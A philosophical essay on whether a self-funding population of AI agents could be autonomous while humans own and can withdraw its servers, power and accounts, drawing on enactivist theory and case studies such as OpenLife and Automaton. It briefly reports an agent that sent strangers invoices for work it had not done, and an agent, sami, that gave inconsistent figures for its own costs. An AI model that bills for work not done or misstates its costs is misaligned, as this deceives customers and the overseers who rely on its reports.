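# Dependence on human-run infrastructure and the autonomy of AI collectives

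## The objection from dependence and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that plans a task, acts through software tools, looks at the result and plans again. Running one costs money because every call to the model uses somebody's computers, and normally the person who wants the work done pays. A few developers have tried to make agents cover their own running costs. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this with six agents but ended up subsidising them.

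Now suppose the attempt succeeded, and a population of 100 agents earns enough every month from selling services online to cover its whole computing bill. People still own the servers, generate the electricity and buy the services, and they could stop. Can this population be autonomous if people can switch it off?

The case against rests on dependence, and it fits in a few lines:

1. The population persists only while it receives certain supplies.
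2. People provide those supplies.
3. People can withdraw them at will.
4. Nothing that persists on such terms is autonomous.
5. So the population is not autonomous.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make a similar argument in *Transforming Agency*, where they deny that ChatGPT is an autonomous agent, partly because its existence and maintenance rely on human intervention. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) endorse that verdict for current generative systems in *Incorporating Machine-Others*. Neither paper discusses a population of AIs that pays its own bills, but a reader who accepts the reasoning could easily extend it to one, because renting a server doesn't give the population ownership of it.

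If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first three describe the world, and an investigator could check them for each supply. The claim about withdrawal, for example, may be true of the company that owns the servers but false of scattered customers, none of whom can do much alone. Premise 4 raises most of the philosophical questions, and its phrase "on such terms" combines three separate complaints without distinguishing them.

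- **The population needs supplies at all.** This complaint would stand even if electricity and hardware fell from the sky.
- **The supplies come from other agents.** This one would stand even if the suppliers had signed a contract they could never break.
- **The population holds its supplies at the suppliers' pleasure.** Here the trouble is the power to withdraw. It remains when nobody has ever used that power and nobody intends to.

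In practice, too, one complaint can hold when the others don't. If the agents had their own solar panels, they would still need as much electricity as before, but the complaints that humans supply it and could withdraw it would no longer apply.

### Four senses of autonomy

Whether any of these complaints succeeds depends on what "autonomous" means. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found no agreed definition in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems. They sorted the competing definitions into two groups. Roughly, behavioural definitions concern what a system does by itself, and constitutive definitions concern how it creates and maintains itself as a system. A finer division into four senses is useful for self-funding agents.

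Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean that an agent acts without step-by-step instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, which developers can govern by adding checkpoints where a person must approve. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that performs all tasks "without oversight or control". The top of that scale combines doing every task unprompted, which depends on skill and permission, with being beyond anyone's control, which depends on power. A system could have a great deal of skill and permission but no power. None of the three complaints counts against autonomy in the engineers' sense, because an agent can work for weeks without a human prompt on a machine that its owner could unplug at any time.

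Sometimes the word means paying one's own way. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its running costs, which include model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The complaint that supplies come from other agents can count against self-funding only where the supplies are gifts or the customers are really donors. Someone who buys electricity at the market price gets it from others but still pays their own way. However, as Qu and colleagues point out, shutting down the host can disable a self-funded agent whatever its balance.

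Moral and political philosophers use "autonomy" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as one who lives by their own reasons and motives, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. A related idea, freedom from another's power, matters most here. The objection about supplies that someone else can withdraw at will applies directly to this freedom, and political philosophers discuss that kind of exposure as domination. However, a person could act entirely on their own reasons while somebody else has the power to stop them.

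The last sense comes from enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science that explains minds by starting from how living things keep themselves going. For enactivists, a system is autonomous when its own activity produces and maintains it as a distinct system and so gives it norms of its own. "Autonomy" without a qualifier has this meaning here. The complaint that a system needs supplies at all challenges its autonomy in this sense, because a system that needs supplies may seem not to maintain itself. The complaint that it depends on other agents also challenges its autonomy, because those agents may do all the maintaining and the system none.

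The objection has a weakness in that it can shift between senses of "autonomy". Premise 4 sounds most convincing when autonomy is a matter of power, because a being that can exist only as long as another allows it is unfree. But if the conclusion is that the population does not produce and maintain itself, the word has changed meaning and the conclusion does not follow. Anyone who wants that enactive conclusion has to defend premise 4 in the enactive sense.

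### Closure, precariousness, norm and niche

Di Paolo and Thompson (2014), in *The Enactive Approach*, define an autonomous system as one that is operationally closed and precarious. Both terms rest on the idea of an enabling condition, something without which a process would stop or never start. In their example, changing an air conditioner's thermostat setting alters the room's temperature, but unplugging it ends temperature regulation altogether. Power is therefore an enabling condition of the regulation, while the particular setting is not.

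A group of processes has *operational closure* if each process enables at least one other process in the group and is enabled by at least one other. In a living cell, for example, the membrane holds the catalysts together. Without it, they would drift apart and the reactions inside would slow down or stop. Those reactions make the components that repair the membrane, so the membrane and the reactions enable each other.

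Di Paolo and Thompson say explicitly that a closed network may need things from outside, so the word "closed" is unfortunate in suggesting a sealed box. Plants, for example, need sunlight to photosynthesise, but the sun does not depend on plants.

Closure alone is also too easy to satisfy. In some computer simulations, a grid of squares can settle into a resting state in which each square's condition depends on its neighbours', but nobody would call the grid autonomous. Autonomy therefore also requires *precariousness*, which means that each process in the network stops or runs down without the support the network provides. A membrane, for example, decays if the network stops repairing it. A process is not precarious if outside help alone would keep it going after the rest of the network was gone.

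On the enactive definition, unconditional support threatens the agents' claim to autonomy more than support that suppliers might withdraw. If suppliers would keep every process running no matter what the agents did, those processes would be less precarious, which would weaken the claim. The possibility that suppliers might pull out does nothing to reduce that precariousness.

A *norm* is a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) remark in *Defining Agency* that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A cell, however, can fail to regain its stability after a disturbance. Its norm is intrinsic because it arises from the cell's own organisation, in which reactions must happen in a certain way or the cell stops existing. In the opposite condition, heteronomy, another party fixes what a system does or what counts as its success. The Internet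 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Enactivism* makes the same distinction between living systems and machines that run only on instructions from outside.

A *niche* is the set of conditions and resources outside an organism that its way of living depends on. For a bacterium, these include the sugar in the surrounding water. Barandiaran and colleagues do not use the word "niche" for this, but they describe how a cell's organisation determines which features of its surroundings matter to it. Although the bacterium does not produce the sugar, its metabolism makes the sugar a food, just as it makes some other chemical a poison.

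### Three conditions for minimal agency

*Defining Agency* is also the source of the test that Barandiaran and Almendros later applied to ChatGPT. The paper surveys definitions of "agent" from robotics, computer science and biology, and concludes that they share the idea of a system that acts on its own account in a particular environment and has goals or norms to act by. From this it draws three conditions for agency that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

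*Individuality* requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings by what it does. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. That kind of identity depends on an observer, whose own identity then needs explaining, and so on without end. The condition poses a problem for any collection of programs that people happen to call a population.

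*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system, more than its surroundings, adjust the terms on which the two interact. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ mirror one another, but the equation for $p$, a part of those conditions, has no counterpart, because the agent changes $p$ over some period $T$ and the environment typically makes no such change in return. For example, a diver who pushes off a cliff goes from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then causes nearly all of the motion. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in much the same way but, unlike the diver, has not acted.

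The three authors considered a simpler criterion, that the agent is whichever party supplies the energy, but rejected it because a gliding bird steers while using almost none of its own energy. So generating the electricity does not by itself make people the source of what the agents do with it.

*Normativity* requires that the system regulate its interactions by norms that it generates or sustains from within. This rules out the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease, because although the person is an individual and the source of the movement, none of their norms regulate it.

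A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother meets only two. It is an individual, and the warmth serves a norm of its own, a body temperature within the range it can survive. But it lacks asymmetry, because the mother does the regulating. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular coupling between system and environment, so the kitten is not an agent with respect to being warmed, though it may still be one in other things it does. By that standard, a system supported by another agent can lack agency over the support and still be a system in its own right, with its own individuality and norms.

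Their full definition of an agent includes dependence. An agent is an "open autonomous system", a network of interdependent processes that relies on conditions that depend on its environment, and that changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help to maintain itself. They add in a footnote that a self-made identity "does not happen in a vacuum", because a system needs a web of relations to develop and survive, and those relations may include links to a community of other agents.

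That footnote is a problem for the objection because it comes from the paper that supplied the test, and it allows that an autonomous system may need others. It doesn't address the complaint about withdrawal at will, because a web of necessary relations may or may not include someone who can cut off the system's support whenever they choose.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT's existence and maintenance rely on human intervention. They could mean that people help to maintain it, or that it does nothing to maintain itself. The second reading is better, because if help from others ruled out individuality, the kitten would not be an individual, and the 2009 paper counts it as one. Contributing nothing to its own upkeep is a good reason to deny a chatbot individuality. That reason might not apply to a self-funding AI population, since paying for its own computing at least looks like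 upkeep.

A population of agents that nobody on Earth could switch off could still fall short of autonomy on other grounds. Barandiaran and Almendros also hold that ChatGPT faces no precariousness, that its training error is a standard wholly external to it, and that it mostly reacts to prompts, though they grant that the additions which turn a model into an agent weaken this last point. Di Paolo and Thompson doubt more generally whether ordinary computers can have precarious closure at all, as opposed to modelling some aspects of it. *Defining Agency* leaves open whether non-living systems can be agents, since it counts life as sufficient for agency but not as necessary. Anyone who judges that a population lacks autonomy should therefore specify whether the reason is its dependence or one of these other defects.

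### The order of the questions

Some of the questions that decide the case need answers to others first, so the order matters.

1. What does the population need, and who supplies each item? The complaints attach to particular supplies, and electricity may fare differently from customers.
2. Does a given supplier merely enable the agents' activity, or also fix what they do and what counts as success? Only fixing these things amounts to heteronomy.
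3. Which processes belong to the collective? If some of the servers, or some of the people who tend them, turn out to be members, then part of the dependence is internal.
4. Is the earning the collective's own activity? This has to wait for the boundary, because money that moves between members is not revenue from outside.
5. How does the remaining dependence compare with that of organisms which nobody hesitates to call autonomous?
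6. How much does the power to withdraw support at will matter, and for which sense of autonomy? An off switch is easy to picture, and a judge who begins with it will tend to hear "free of another's power" every time somebody says "autonomous".

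## Listing what the agents need and who supplies it

We can list what the agents need by following one job from beginning to end and writing down everything whose absence would stop it. This works better than starting from a bill, which lists only what somebody charges for. Suppose a customer orders a translation from one of the 100 agents. The order arrives through the agent's account on an online marketplace. A program on a rented server picks it up and calls a language model, which runs on more servers and uses more electricity. The agent sends back the translation, and a payment company moves the money. If the program crashes halfway through, somebody restarts it.

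Two of these eight supplies are easy to confuse. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and *inference* is running the model on a new input. A company can sell inference for years without giving anyone the weights.

The table assumes that the 100 agents rent all their servers from one hosting company and buy inference from one AI company.

| Supply | Who supplies it | Do the agents pay? | Is there a substitute? | Who can withdraw it? |
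|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A power company, through the host | Yes, as part of the rent | The host may have a generator or a second supplier; the agents have neither | The power company or the host |
| Hardware | The host | Yes, as rent | Other hosts, if they accept the agents as customers | The host |
| Model weights | The AI company that trained the model | Yes, as part of the price of inference | Models with downloadable weights, perhaps weaker ones | The AI company, unless the agents use a downloaded copy |
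| Inference | The AI company | Yes, for each call | Other AI companies, or a downloaded model on rented hardware | The AI company |
| Accounts | Email providers, marketplaces and publishing sites; often a person who signs up | Often not | Rival sites, though many try to keep programs out | Each site, and the person who holds the account |
| Payment services | Payment companies or cryptocurrency networks | Yes, in fees | Usually another service | The payment company, or whoever controls the wallet |
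| Customers | Scattered people and firms | No, they pay the agents | Other customers | Each customer for their own orders; a marketplace for all its customers at once |
| Repair | The host's technicians and the operator's engineers | The host's, yes; the operator's, often not | Agents can fix some of their own code but can't replace a dead disk | The host or the operator |

The host appears in three rows (electricity, hardware and repair), so one company's decision could remove all three supplies at once. The customers share a single row, though there may be thousands of them. Checking which names recur in the last column is therefore a better way to measure dependence than counting rows.

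Paying for a service doesn't make it secure, either. The agents pay their host but not their email provider, and both can stop serving them.

A product listed under "substitute" can be on sale and still be out of the agents' reach. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which owners of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, offer spare capacity and agents bid for it from their own cryptocurrency wallets. With many sellers, losing one would matter less. The paper describes the result as agents maintaining themselves "without human financial intermediation". That claim covers only the finances, and somebody still has to own and power the processors.

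### What people supplied in OpenLife

The most detailed public record of agents trying to cover their own costs comes from OpenLife, a six-agent project that Masumori and colleagues began in late March 2026. Their paper covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June. The agents had no assigned tasks, and each was supposed to keep itself running. Two agents, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "me" used GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, ran on a local machine with Gemma 4 26B, whose weights anyone can download.

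A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an OpenLife agent has to recover its context each time. A timer called the heartbeat starts a session. The software then loads text files in which the agent has written who it is and how it should act, and the agent can look up past events in a store of linked statements. Some background programs tidy the memory, and others suggest what the agent could do next. Every model call reduces the agent's balance, and the researchers treat a balance of zero as death.

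Waking up was itself expensive. At first the heartbeat came every five minutes, and dozens of overnight wakings at a few cents each used up most of a day's budget, so the researchers lengthened the interval. In a diary entry for its fourth day, sami reported a much higher cost of USD 0.73 per start. Its 14 starts that day cost USD 10.22, about half of the money it had available.

Remembering could also be expensive. Masumori and colleagues used twelve questions to test several ways of retrieving information from sami's memory. Giving the model an index of the whole memory took about 20,000 tokens per question (tokens are the word fragments that companies charge for when a model is used). Following the links between stored statements took 721 tokens, and another model rated the resulting answers slightly higher without knowing which method had produced them. The test was tiny, but a 28-fold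 difference in tokens matters to an agent that pays for each one.

Each agent began with USD 600, which *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026) described as thirty days' worth. None of the six earned enough to continue before that money ran out. Masumori and colleagues say this was because the agents weren't yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned them, and because programs have few ways to earn money on the internet. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running on an allowance of USD 15 a day.

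Around day 79, sami gathered 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for USD 5, equal to eight hours of the allowance. The paper calls this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task the researchers assigned, but describes outside revenue as negligible.

The agents did better in other areas than they did at earning. They became more active without prompting, and their individual writing became easier to tell apart, although they still sounded much alike in group chat. They also settled into different positions in the group. The others addressed sami most often, liv addressed others the most, and nyx stayed at the edge. The researchers changed the agents' instructions during the run, and they say they cannot cleanly separate the effects of that change from what emerged by itself.

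People supplied several of the needs in the table for free. They created accounts, repaired failures and built things that the agents asked for. Much of this was unavoidable because many websites require a phone number or a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The researchers also metered the money, watched what the agents did and could halt any of them. If an agent had sold USD 15 worth of essays every day, it would have covered its expenses but still received all of this labour for free.

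### What happened after the paper

The book did find more readers. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*, a post on sami's own blog, reports that by 2 August it had become three volumes with six sales, totalling USD 30 (samiopenlife, 2026). One man had bought each volume as it came out, making up half of those sales. The latest figure is an eleventh sale on 12 August, again at USD 5, recorded in *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* (samiopenlife).

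If all eleven copies sold for USD 5 each, sami took in USD 55 over roughly 60 days. An allowance of USD 15 a day comes to USD 900 over the same period, so sales would have covered about 6% of it.

Sami's accounts of its own costs are much less reliable than its sales counts. On day 58, samiopenlife reported in *What $15 a Day Buys You* that it had cost USD 870 so far. Three weeks later, samiopenlife put the total at USD 2,370 in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Both totals can be right only if spending rose to about USD 71 a day in between. Sami seems to have multiplied the number of days it had existed by the daily rate it assumed at the time, which was USD 15 in the first post and USD 30 in the second. The paper's figures, USD 600 at the start and then USD 15 a day from 9 May, come to about USD 1,140 by day 79.

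The USD 50 in that second title is also puzzling. Sami says it came from building a bot for a client in the second week, more than two months before the sale that the paper calls the first. The researchers may have helped arrange the job, which would explain why the paper limits its claim to income outside assigned tasks. Either way, USD 50 would not have changed the outcome.

According to the paper, the researchers stayed, all six agents fell short, and sami relied on the allowance like the others. Press retellings are more dramatic. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that the researchers walked away, five agents ran out of money and shut down, and sami survived by working as a freelancer would. The paper contradicts nearly all of that account.

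### Agents that must pay or stop

OpenLife's researchers stepped in when the money ran out. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent program that appeared in February 2026, is supposed to work without such a rescue. On its first start the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, and from then on the agent's behaviour depends on its balance. There are four tiers:

- **Normal.** The agent uses a leading model and wakes often.
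- **Low compute.** It switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks it can do without.
- **Critical.** It uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
- **Dead.** The balance is zero and the agent stops.

This is a sensible design for spending, but the makers' claims about earning go well beyond the evidence. The project's page calls Automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence and says that honest, voluntarily paid work is the only way for an agent to survive. The same page lists a command that lets the creator add funds, so an agent can also survive on its creator's money.

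Sigil Wen, who created the program, told an interviewer that thousands of agents were already running and that some had used up USD 1,000 in server credits within minutes (TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). The next day, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that it had not yet been verified whether the project's computing service worked at any meaningful scale. Fortune Cat, an agent, reported in its post *Surviving as an AI Agent* that it had about USD 7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours, but the balance alone is not enough to tell how much of the money came from customers and how much from whoever set the agent up.

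Automaton is also a useful case for reading the last column of the inventory. Its agents run on Conway Cloud, which sells them servers, inference and web domains in one place and doesn't require a human account. The agents still depend on people, though they may appear not to. Wen mentions on the project's page that he has bought more servers for the service, and the models on offer include ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Conway Cloud closed, an agent would lose most of its supplies at once. If one of the AI companies stopped selling to Conway Cloud, the agents would lose that company's models, even though they had never dealt with the company directly.

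### What other agents have earned

Few tests record both income and spending, and Qu and colleagues complained in April 2026 that benchmarks did not measure the two together. Bottleneck Labs has since run two small tests that do. In one, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company gave an agent a working phone app, a bank account, a computer and unlimited inference, and told it to grow the business. After 24 hours, the app had gone from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue, and the company put the loss at USD 447.

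In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models then got USD 300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They too earned nothing, and they spent about USD 2,800 on inference and USD 360 on purchases. Most of them chose to sleep for more than half the time. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers USD 12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices. Checks of a population's earnings should therefore count only money received.

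These tests lasted only three days, so they are weak evidence of what the same models could do in a year. Most accounts of longer runs are self-reports. Olivia (2026) reported in *I am an autonomous AI agent* that it had taken in USD 54 from two sales after ten weeks of selling tools to programmers. Qu and colleagues mention a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about USD 200 in a week.

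The largest sum is in *I gave my AI agent $50*, a builder's account of an agent called Earendel that sold collections of prompts. Earendel took in USD 880.30 from 26 paid sales in seven days, most of it in the last two. That might well have covered a week of computing. But this is only one week of sales, and amounts such as 150, 77, 57.50 and 50 dollars suggest that some buyers chose what to pay, perhaps because they liked the experiment. The aim was for Earendel to buy its own computer, but its builder placed the order.

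Some platforms now run many such agents at once. On iLands, a service that opened in July 2026, agents must pay for their computing in the platform's own currency, and a new agent receives a starting grant worth roughly USD 3 to USD 10, according to Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026). The company counted more than 89,000 agents in early October. In September, 173 agents were dormant because their money had run out, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. The rest were not necessarily earning a living, since some may not have spent their grants yet. Wren, an agent that was still active, wrote on 29 September that it had resources for five more days and had never earned anything.

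build or die's *The Graveyard*, a public list from another platform, records 66 stopped agents. Most stopped when their deposits ran out. A few carry the label "user killed", which means that a person ended them, and an inventory should keep these apart from the bankruptcies. More revenue might have saved an agent that ran out of money, but it gives no protection against a user who has decided to stop it.

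Cryptocurrency projects are another possible source of evidence. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a case study of how agents behaved and how successive generations developed in Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents control their own wallets and social media accounts and create new agents. An agent needs control of a wallet to pay its own bills, but having that control doesn't show that it takes in more money than it spends.

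None of these records shows a population covering its whole bill from sales for months. The 100-agent example is therefore still hypothetical, and its agents take in far more than the real ones did. Each takes in USD 18 a day, about twenty times what sami averaged over the summer.

### Break-even and the reserve

Qu and colleagues write their condition for self-funding as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\geq\;C_{\text{op}}$$

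Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is all the running costs over the same period. These include the cost of failed attempts, which is easy to forget. If an agent needs three tries to finish a job, the two failures use inference but bring in no revenue.

In the 100-agent example, operating costs are USD 1,500 a day, or USD 15 per agent, the same as OpenLife's allowance. Daily revenue is USD 1,800, which leaves a surplus of USD 300. The population also has a reserve of USD 9,000, equal to 30 days of that surplus.

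USD 15 may be too low. Qu and colleagues cite one cheap model that costs about a dollar an hour, or USD 24 a day for an agent that never pauses. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents averaged about USD 133 a day each in inference, despite sleeping so much. At that rate, 100 agents would cost more than USD 13,000 a day and, without income, would exhaust the reserve in about 16 hours. Whether a population covers its costs therefore depends heavily on which models it uses and how often they run, so the inventory should include both.

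The inequality also counts only the costs that the agents pay. If an engineer spends her evenings repairing their software without pay, her work doesn't appear in $C_{\text{op}}$, and the population can break even because of it. One remedy is to estimate what the free supplies would cost and add that to $C_{\text{op}}$. Suppose the 100 agents need four hours of repair a day, and an engineer would charge USD 100 an hour. Full costs would then be USD 1,900 a day, and the daily surplus of USD 300 would become a deficit of USD 100.

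Even when the condition holds, a population can run out of cash, because the condition concerns expected revenue and actual revenue varies from day to day. An agent may also have to pay for its model calls before its own users pay it, as *TokenBank* (2026) points out. Suppose all the customers in the example switch from paying on delivery to paying ten days later. The agents still earn USD 1,800 for every USD 1,500 they spend, but no cash arrives for ten days, and the reserve runs out after six.

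The arithmetic is simple. If daily costs $C$ exceed daily revenue $R$, a reserve $B$ lasts

$$T=\frac{B}{C-R}\ \text{days}$$

With $B = 9{,}000$, some possible shocks look like this. All amounts are in US dollars.

| What happens | Costs per day | Revenue per day | Change in reserve per day | How long the agents can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1,500 | 1,800 | +300 | No limit from money |
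| Costs rise by 25% | 1,875 | 1,800 | −75 | 120 days |
| Customers worth a third of revenue leave | 1,500 | 1,200 | −300 | 30 days |
| All income stops | 1,500 | 0 | −1,500 | 6 days |
| The only host withdraws | 0 | 0 | 0 | They stop at once |

The population would at least break even if costs rose by up to 20%. If they rose by 25%, it would lose money but have four months to raise prices or find cheaper models. Losing all income would be much more serious. The reserve would then last six days, though the agents could stretch it by spending less, as Automaton's tiers are meant to make them do. If they halved their costs once half the reserve was gone, it would last nine days.

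The last row is different in kind. Qu and colleagues call this dependence on one host a "choke point", and an account tied to somebody's identity can be one too. A reserve helps only if the agents can keep running while they spend it. If that choke point failed, the 100 agents would stop with the full USD 9,000 unspent, and even USD 9 million would not keep them running longer.

The reserve also belongs in the inventory, because someone may be able to withdraw it. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which agents share a wallet with their developer, who can hinder them by taking the money out. If the developer of the 100 agents emptied such a wallet, the population would still earn USD 300 a day more than it spent, but it would have no reserve, so one day of low income could leave it unable to pay the host.

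## Telling openness to an environment from outside control

People supply everything the 100 agents need, but a supplier can keep something going without deciding what it does. The air conditioner that Di Paolo and Thompson use to explain enabling conditions is an example. The power company keeps it running, but the person at the thermostat chooses the temperature. If anyone governs the machine, it is that person, even though the machine depends far more on the power company.

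So even a household appliance can depend on something outside itself without being controlled by it. Enactivists have distinguished dependence from control from the start, and some also argue that a system must need things from its environment to be autonomous.

### Self-law and external law

The vocabulary comes from the biologist Francisco Varela, whose *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979; annotated edition by Di Paolo and Thompson, 2025) proposed a theory of how living systems produce and maintain themselves. According to *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a dictionary of the theory (Whitaker, 2003), Varela read "autonomy" literally as "self-law". He equated its opposite, "allonomy" or "external law", with control. Later enactivists mostly call it heteronomy. In this usage, a system loses autonomy when something else sets its law, not when it needs food or sunlight.

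Varela also used different words for what happens when the outside world affects each kind of system. Whitaker reproduces a table that pairs control with "input" and "output", and autonomy with "perturbations" and "compensations". A perturbation is a disturbance that a system responds to in its own way. When the temperature drops, a dog may shiver, curl up or move nearer the fire, but the cold does not determine which. Someone who types 200 into a cash machine, by contrast, has specified what should come out. In his preface, Varela compared dealing with a controlled system to giving instructions, where the typical failure is an error, and dealing with an autonomous system to having a conversation, where the typical failure is a misunderstanding.

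Thompson (2007) makes the same distinction in *Mind in Life*. He describes cells, ant colonies and people as self-determining, and a cash machine as controlled from outside because people designed it to do what they want. His inclusion of ant colonies means that a collective can count as autonomous.

Humberto Maturana, Varela's teacher and co-author, thought there was no line between systems that can be instructed from outside and systems that can't. Villalobos and Ward (2015) set out his reasoning in *Living Systems*. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers it to play, but what happens inside depends entirely on how the recorder is built, so the press does not instruct it. Maturana held that this is true of every physical system, so a cash machine is no more open to instruction than a cell.

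I think most readers would grant that Maturana is right about the causes, but his point leaves out what matters for control, which is how finely somebody outside can select what a system does. The person at the cash machine can choose the outcome by choosing a number, because the machine's wiring reliably turns each number into that amount of money. The philosopher James Woodward, writing about causation in biology in 2010, used a radio to make a similar distinction. The on-off switch determines whether anything plays, and the tuning dial determines which station. Both work only through the radio's circuits, but only the dial lets a person select among many outcomes.

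Selling a service does not by itself put the agents under anyone's control either. Whitaker reports that Varela treated autonomy and control as complementary descriptions, so an observer could assign a self-producing system a job within a larger system without denying that it produced itself. Customers, for example, may think of the 100 agents purely as a translation service. But Varela denied autonomy to machines in which every change is subordinate to making something other than themselves. The agents would be such machines if they did nothing except translate and people did all the work of keeping them going.

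### Jonas on need and freedom

Di Paolo and Thompson read Varela's 1979 book as formally defining autonomy in a way that requires only closure. On this reading, a system could need outside supplies and still be autonomous, but the need contributed nothing to its autonomy. The idea that need contributes a great deal comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas started from metabolism. An organism continually breaks down and replaces its own material but remains the same organism, so its identity must lie in its form, the organisation that the matter passes through. A stone, by contrast, remains the same stone by remaining the same matter. Jonas saw a kind of freedom in metabolism, because the organism needs no particular molecule.

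However, an organism's form lasts only while new matter keeps arriving. The organism's ability to exchange its matter is also a need to do so, and Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". If the exchange stopped, the organism would no longer depend on the world, but it would be dead. Jonas argued that because an organism's survival is never guaranteed, its existence is at stake in what it does, and it must turn to the outside world for what it lacks.

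If he was right, the agents must need something in order to have anything to gain or lose, so their need for supplies doesn't in itself count against their autonomy.

Jonas would not have helped the agents' defenders much, though, because he contrasted organisms with engines. A living body's metabolism continually makes the body itself, whereas fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, and the engine stays intact when the tank is empty. A server resembles the engine because electricity passes through it and leaves the processors unchanged. If the 100 agents failed to pay their rent, the files that define them could sit on a disk for years until somebody restarted them.

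A defender might reply that we should look at the activity rather than the files. The activity would decay even if the files did not, because the customers would find other translators, the accounts would lapse and the half-finished jobs would be worthless. This reply has some force, but it changes the subject of the claim from the software to the business. The business would then be the thing that resembles an organism, and the software would be one of its more durable parts.

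### How need could give a system norms

Showing that something is at stake for an organism does not yet show that some conditions are better for it than others. Andreas Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, drew on Jonas to argue that self-production is enough to give organisms purposes of their own. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, replied that self-production is all or nothing, since a cell either produces itself or has stopped. A cell that can absorb a shock without failing is robust, but neither self-production nor robustness makes one survivable state worse for it than another.

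Di Paolo argued that things can be better or worse for a system only if it can in some way register that it is nearing the limit of what it can survive, and act to turn back before reaching it. He called this ability *adaptivity*.

After a 25% rise in costs, the 100 agents' reserve lasts 120 days. A population that never checked its balance would be robust for those four months, working on day 119 exactly as it had on the first day, and would then stop. An adaptive population would respond to the falling balance before the reserve ran out, changing what it did until it stopped losing money.

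Bacteria offer better evidence than a made-up balance sheet. Di Paolo and Thompson describe findings that, in some species, a cell's response to a chemical depends on its metabolism as well as its sensors. For decades, biologists had studied how bacteria swim towards food as if hunger made no difference. But chemicals that excite the same sensors as food do not attract these bacteria if the cell can't digest them. An investigator could look for something comparable in the agents, such as whether they give up work that resembles a source of income but never brings in money.

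The definition of autonomy later came to include precariousness, and therefore need. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that an autonomous system's parts are always running down, and that it can delay its breakdown only with energy and matter from outside. On their account, autonomy requires a relation to the outside world. Precariousness also gives the system its norms, they say, since whatever happens can help either to keep it going or to end it.

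For Di Paolo, adaptivity means that an already autonomous system regulates itself to keep itself going. Self-correction alone is not enough, since a heater with a thermostat also corrects a bad trend. Automaton's spending tiers look adaptive, but a programmer wrote them. Whether they qualify depends on whose standard the tiers apply.

### Three questions to ask of a supply

These distinctions give a test that works supply by supply:

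1. Would the activity stop without it?
2. While the supply continues, does it also fix which activity occurs?
3. Does the supplier decide what counts as success?

If only the first answer is yes, the agents depend on the supply, but nobody controls them through it. If either of the other answers is yes, the agents are heteronomous, at least in the part of their activity that the supplier fixes. "Fix" has to mean more than "affect", because practically everything affects an agent that works online. One way to check is to ask whether the supplier could choose what the agents do by varying the supply, as someone chooses a station with a tuning dial.

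The table includes price rises, which aren't strictly supplies, because they are the most common way for the terms of a supply to change.

| Supply or change | Would the activity stop without it? | Does it fix which activity occurs? | Does the supplier decide what counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | No | No |
| Rented hardware | Yes | Only within broad limits, such as memory and speed | No |
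| Price rise | Does not apply; the rise makes existing supplies harder to afford | No, if several responses would work | No |
| System prompt | Usually not | To a large extent | Often |
| Model weights | Yes | To a large extent, together with the prompt | During training, yes; afterwards it depends who can change them |

Electricity is the easy case. If the power company switched from wind to gas, the agents' translations would be the same. The company can stop the agents' work by cutting the power, but it can't choose what they do while the power is on.

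**Rented hardware** is nearly as easy a case. The host sets some outer limits, because a server's memory restricts which models can run on it and a slow server might rule out live interpreting. Within those limits, the agents still decide what to do, and the same machines could run translation, essay writing or trading.

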